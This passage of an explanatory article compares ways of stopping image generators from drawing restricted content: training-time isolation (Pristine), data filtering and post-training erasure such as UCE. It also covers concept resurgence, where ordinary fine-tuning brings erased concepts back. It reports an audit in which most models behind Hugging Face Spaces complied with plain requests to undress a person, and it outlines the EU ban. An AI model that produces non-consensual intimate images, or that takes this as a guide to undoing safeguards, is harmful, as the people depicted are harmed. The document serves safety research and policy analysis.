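Pristine has the best balanced scores, and UCE is the best of the four interventions applied after training. Plain filtering also beats UCE on all three scores and comes within 0.03 of Pristine, so most of Pristine's advantage over UCE comes from knowing the list before training, and only a little from its branches.

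The branches matter more for the quality of allowed pictures. FID was 7.92 for the model trained on everything, 8.35 for Pristine, 10.72 with filtered data and 12.43 after UCE. On VQAScore, which measures how well a picture fits its whole prompt, the models scored 0.68, 0.63, 0.48 and 0.31, respectively. To check whether Pristine's advantage came only from its extra parameters, the team used MMJiT, a transformer-based generator, to train a filtered model of the same size as Pristine. It was no better than the smaller filtered model.

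Pristine also resisted prompts that describe a restricted object without naming it, such as a small red beetle with black spots. The model trained on everything drew the object 32.3% of the time, while the filtered model and Pristine each did so 2.8% of the time.

### How far the test favours Pristine

The Dog Setting is an unusual safety problem because it restricts 869 classes, 87% of the total. Operators normally block a small part of what a generator can draw, and the later methods are designed for that. UCE had broken down when Gandikota and colleagues erased 500 artists at once, so the Dog Setting is a severe test for it.

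The balanced precision and recall may also penalise harmless substitutes. A method scores worse if its pictures for restricted prompts look like real pictures of restricted classes. These classes cover almost everything except dogs, so an edited model that produces an ordinary street for "garbage truck" would probably lose points. In the published examples for indirect descriptions, Pristine produces a dog, which is the substitute least likely to be penalised.

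Unlike CGCE, none of the four methods checks the whole prompt before it acts. On prompts that name the object, a simple word filter would be hard to beat. If it blocked every prompt that named a restricted class and sent the rest to the model trained on everything, accuracy would be 0.82 on allowed classes and zero on restricted ones, giving a balanced accuracy of 0.90, slightly above Pristine's. The filter would do far worse on the indirect descriptions, so results on those are better evidence for Pristine.

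The allowed classes in the Dog Setting also have few close relatives among the restricted ones. To test a less convenient division, the team chose 150 allowed classes at random, so that golden retrievers, for example, were allowed but Labradors were not. With the Stable Diffusion architecture, Pristine's accuracy on allowed classes was only 0.54, compared with 0.71 for the model trained on everything. The filtered model scored 0.55 and matched Pristine's balanced accuracy and precision. So changing the training doesn't avoid damage to related concepts. The team did not run UCE or the other later methods on this division, so it's unclear which approach would have done better.

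Another experiment comes closer to a fair comparison of timing. The team took an MMJiT model already trained on all the data, replaced its attention layers with the three branches and trained it on all the data again. This model had a balanced accuracy of 0.93 and a balanced precision of 0.40, compared with 0.95 and 0.57 for the model that had the branches from the start. Isolation therefore worked better when the branches were there from the start, although the late version suppressed the named objects just as completely.

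Sundara Rajan and colleagues concede that new restrictions can arise after training and that these still require unlearning or safeguards during use, so they don't present their method as a replacement for later interventions. For example, a company that receives a request from an artist after training can't add the artist's pictures to the unsafe branch of the finished model.

### A larger and less tidy dataset

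The team also trained MMJiT on CC12M, a set of twelve million captioned web pictures. They restricted eleven categories, including guns, bladed weapons, children, copyrighted characters, famous artworks, dogs and jeans, but not nudity. A vision-language model found at least one restricted category in 38% of the pictures. Because the pictures often show many things, the team dropped the safe branch and let the shared branch learn all the allowed content.

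| Training | Restricted content drawn on request | DPG-Bench | PRISM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All data | 56.42% | 84.21 | 5.59 |
| Allowed data only | 5.87% | 79.30 | 4.79 |
| Pristine | 13.29% | 82.31 | 5.02 |

The two benchmarks measure how well pictures follow prompts for allowed content. By these figures, Pristine recovers 61% of the quality that filtering lost on DPG-Bench but only 29% on PRISM-Bench, and it produces restricted content more than twice as often as the filtered model. Pristine no longer has the unsafe branch, so its remaining parts must have learned some of the restricted content, possibly from restricted pictures that the labelling missed.

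The true rates are probably higher for all three models, because the team told the vision-language model judging the pictures to reject any object that looked malformed. A badly drawn but recognisable handgun would therefore count as a success for safety.

### After the weights are public

An edit to the weights stays in every published copy of a model, unlike a separate guard. But users usually train a published model further on their own pictures, for example to teach it a new style or product, and this ordinary use can bring an erased concept back.

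Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, call this "concept resurgence". They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion v1.4 and v2.1 with seven methods, then trained the models on harmless pictures from the same domain. After erasing 100 celebrities, for instance, they trained on pictures of other celebrities. The table gives the share of pictures that still showed the erased content before and after this training, for four of the methods on v1.4. EraseDiff, like ESD, erases by fine-tuning.

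| Method | Celebrities | Objects | Unsafe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14.4% → 95.0% | 19.2% → 99.0% | 54.7% → 84.0% |
| EraseDiff | 0.0% → 69.3% | 0.2% → 99.5% | 31.7% → 87.6% |
| MACE | 4.2% → 39.1% | 4.5% → 3.3% | 27.5% → 31.9% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 2.3% → 3.0% | 64.9% → 67.0% |

Further training almost completely undid the two fine-tuning methods for celebrities or objects, but hardly changed UCE's edit. Suriyakumar and colleagues suspect that UCE's edit lasts because it redirects a name directly to a more general concept, such as "a person". UCE's stability matters little for unsafe content, though, because almost two thirds of its pictures were already unsafe before the further training. In at least one test with objects, UCE and three other methods also sometimes produced an erased object after the further training when prompted for an allowed one, such as a car instead of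 an aeroplane.

Their explanation is that the new training shares directions with the erased concept. Learning one face changes weights that help to draw other faces too. They support this with a proof for a simplified, linear diffusion model. If the earlier erasure was complete, the part of the training gradient that points back towards the erased concept has a size of at least

$$2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

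where $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise at step $t$ and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between the new training and the erased concept. Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that any overlap at all makes some resurgence inevitable. The formula doesn't support quite so much. It defines $\gamma$ as the smallest overlap among all the directions of the new training, so a single direction at right angles to the erased concept makes it zero, and the bound then guarantees nothing. The experiments are the stronger evidence, though they too come from academic benchmarks and not from models in commercial use.

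Filtering data and removing branches might hold up better, since further training should have less to revive. But Sundara Rajan and colleagues report no test of Pristine after further training, and Pristine's 13.29% on CC12M suggests that something is left. Filtering also can't stop users from teaching a published model new things. OpenAI counted on this same flexibility when it filtered too much rather than too little.

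For Suriyakumar and colleagues, resurgence also makes it unclear who is responsible. A user who trains a published model on harmless pictures may not realise that the developer's protection has disappeared. Unless the developer erases the content permanently, which no method can yet guarantee, some of the responsibility passes to a user who did nothing unusual.

### Safeguards that nobody installed

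Many generators in public use seem to have no effective safeguard. Hugging Face, the largest platform for open models, also hosts "Spaces", web apps in which visitors can try a model directly. For *Unmoderated by Design* (July 2026), the European non-profit AI Forensics identified nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces. It gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a single, plainly worded request to undress that person. Seven of the nine complied.

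AI Forensics made no attempt to disguise the request, so even a basic prompt filter could probably have stopped it. Only 3% of the Spaces it audited showed any sign of checking their output, although Hugging Face's rules forbid intimate pictures made without consent. According to IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children*, lead researcher Paul Bouchaud said that developers can choose whether to add safeguards and that many have not.

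To see what people ask for, AI Forensics also set up Spaces that recorded requests without producing pictures. Over seven days, these Spaces received more than 1,000 requests, 73% of them sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise a person. Nearly all of the targets were women, and 6.7% of the requests targeted a minor. Visitors to a few test apps don't represent all users of image editors, and some may have tried repeatedly because the apps returned nothing. But the requests leave little doubt that people use such tools for abuse.

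Visitors to a Space don't download the model's weights, so the platform could filter prompts and scan pictures for every Space at once, as AI Forensics recommends. In August, it added a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of producing such pictures. None of this would stop people who download a model and run it themselves.

### What the EU ban asks of providers

Since 2 December 2026, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

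A system that merely could produce such material is not automatically illegal. The law firm's summary in William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) describes two cases in which a provider may not put a system on the market. In the first, producing the material is the system's purpose. The second, which matters for general image generators, has two conditions:

- the material is a foreseeable and reproducible result of how the system works, without significant technical modification;
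- the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards that reliably prevent this result and correct misuse that people observe or report.

Changing the training is relevant to the first condition, because a model that never learned to draw nudity may not generate it reproducibly. Plug-and-play interventions are relevant to the second. The law's recitals give examples of both kinds of measure: cleaning the training data, training a model to refuse, filtering its output, restricting its use and detecting abuse. William Fry infers that contractual terms alone would hardly be enough. Because providers have a duty to correct misuse, they also can't rely entirely on decisions made before training.

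The ban depends on whether the person can be identified and has consented, and neither fact is in a text embedding or a noise estimate. A provider that suppresses all nudity goes further than the law requires and blocks anatomical drawings and classical sculpture. A provider that wants to allow such images needs other measures, such as checks on uploaded photographs of people.

For published weights, much will depend on what counts as a significant technical modification. If deleting a detachable guard does not count as one, the provider may be held responsible for what the unguarded model produces. During the negotiations, AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argued that open-source providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse or jailbreak their systems. The final wording is partly in line with this position, since it asks for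 reasonable safeguards rather than perfect ones. The European Commission's draft guidelines on the ban are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

National authorities and the EU's AI Office are responsible for enforcement, which started slowly. A German think tank found that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible on the ban's first day, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays a report by Politico. Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed the bodies meant to act against such sites.
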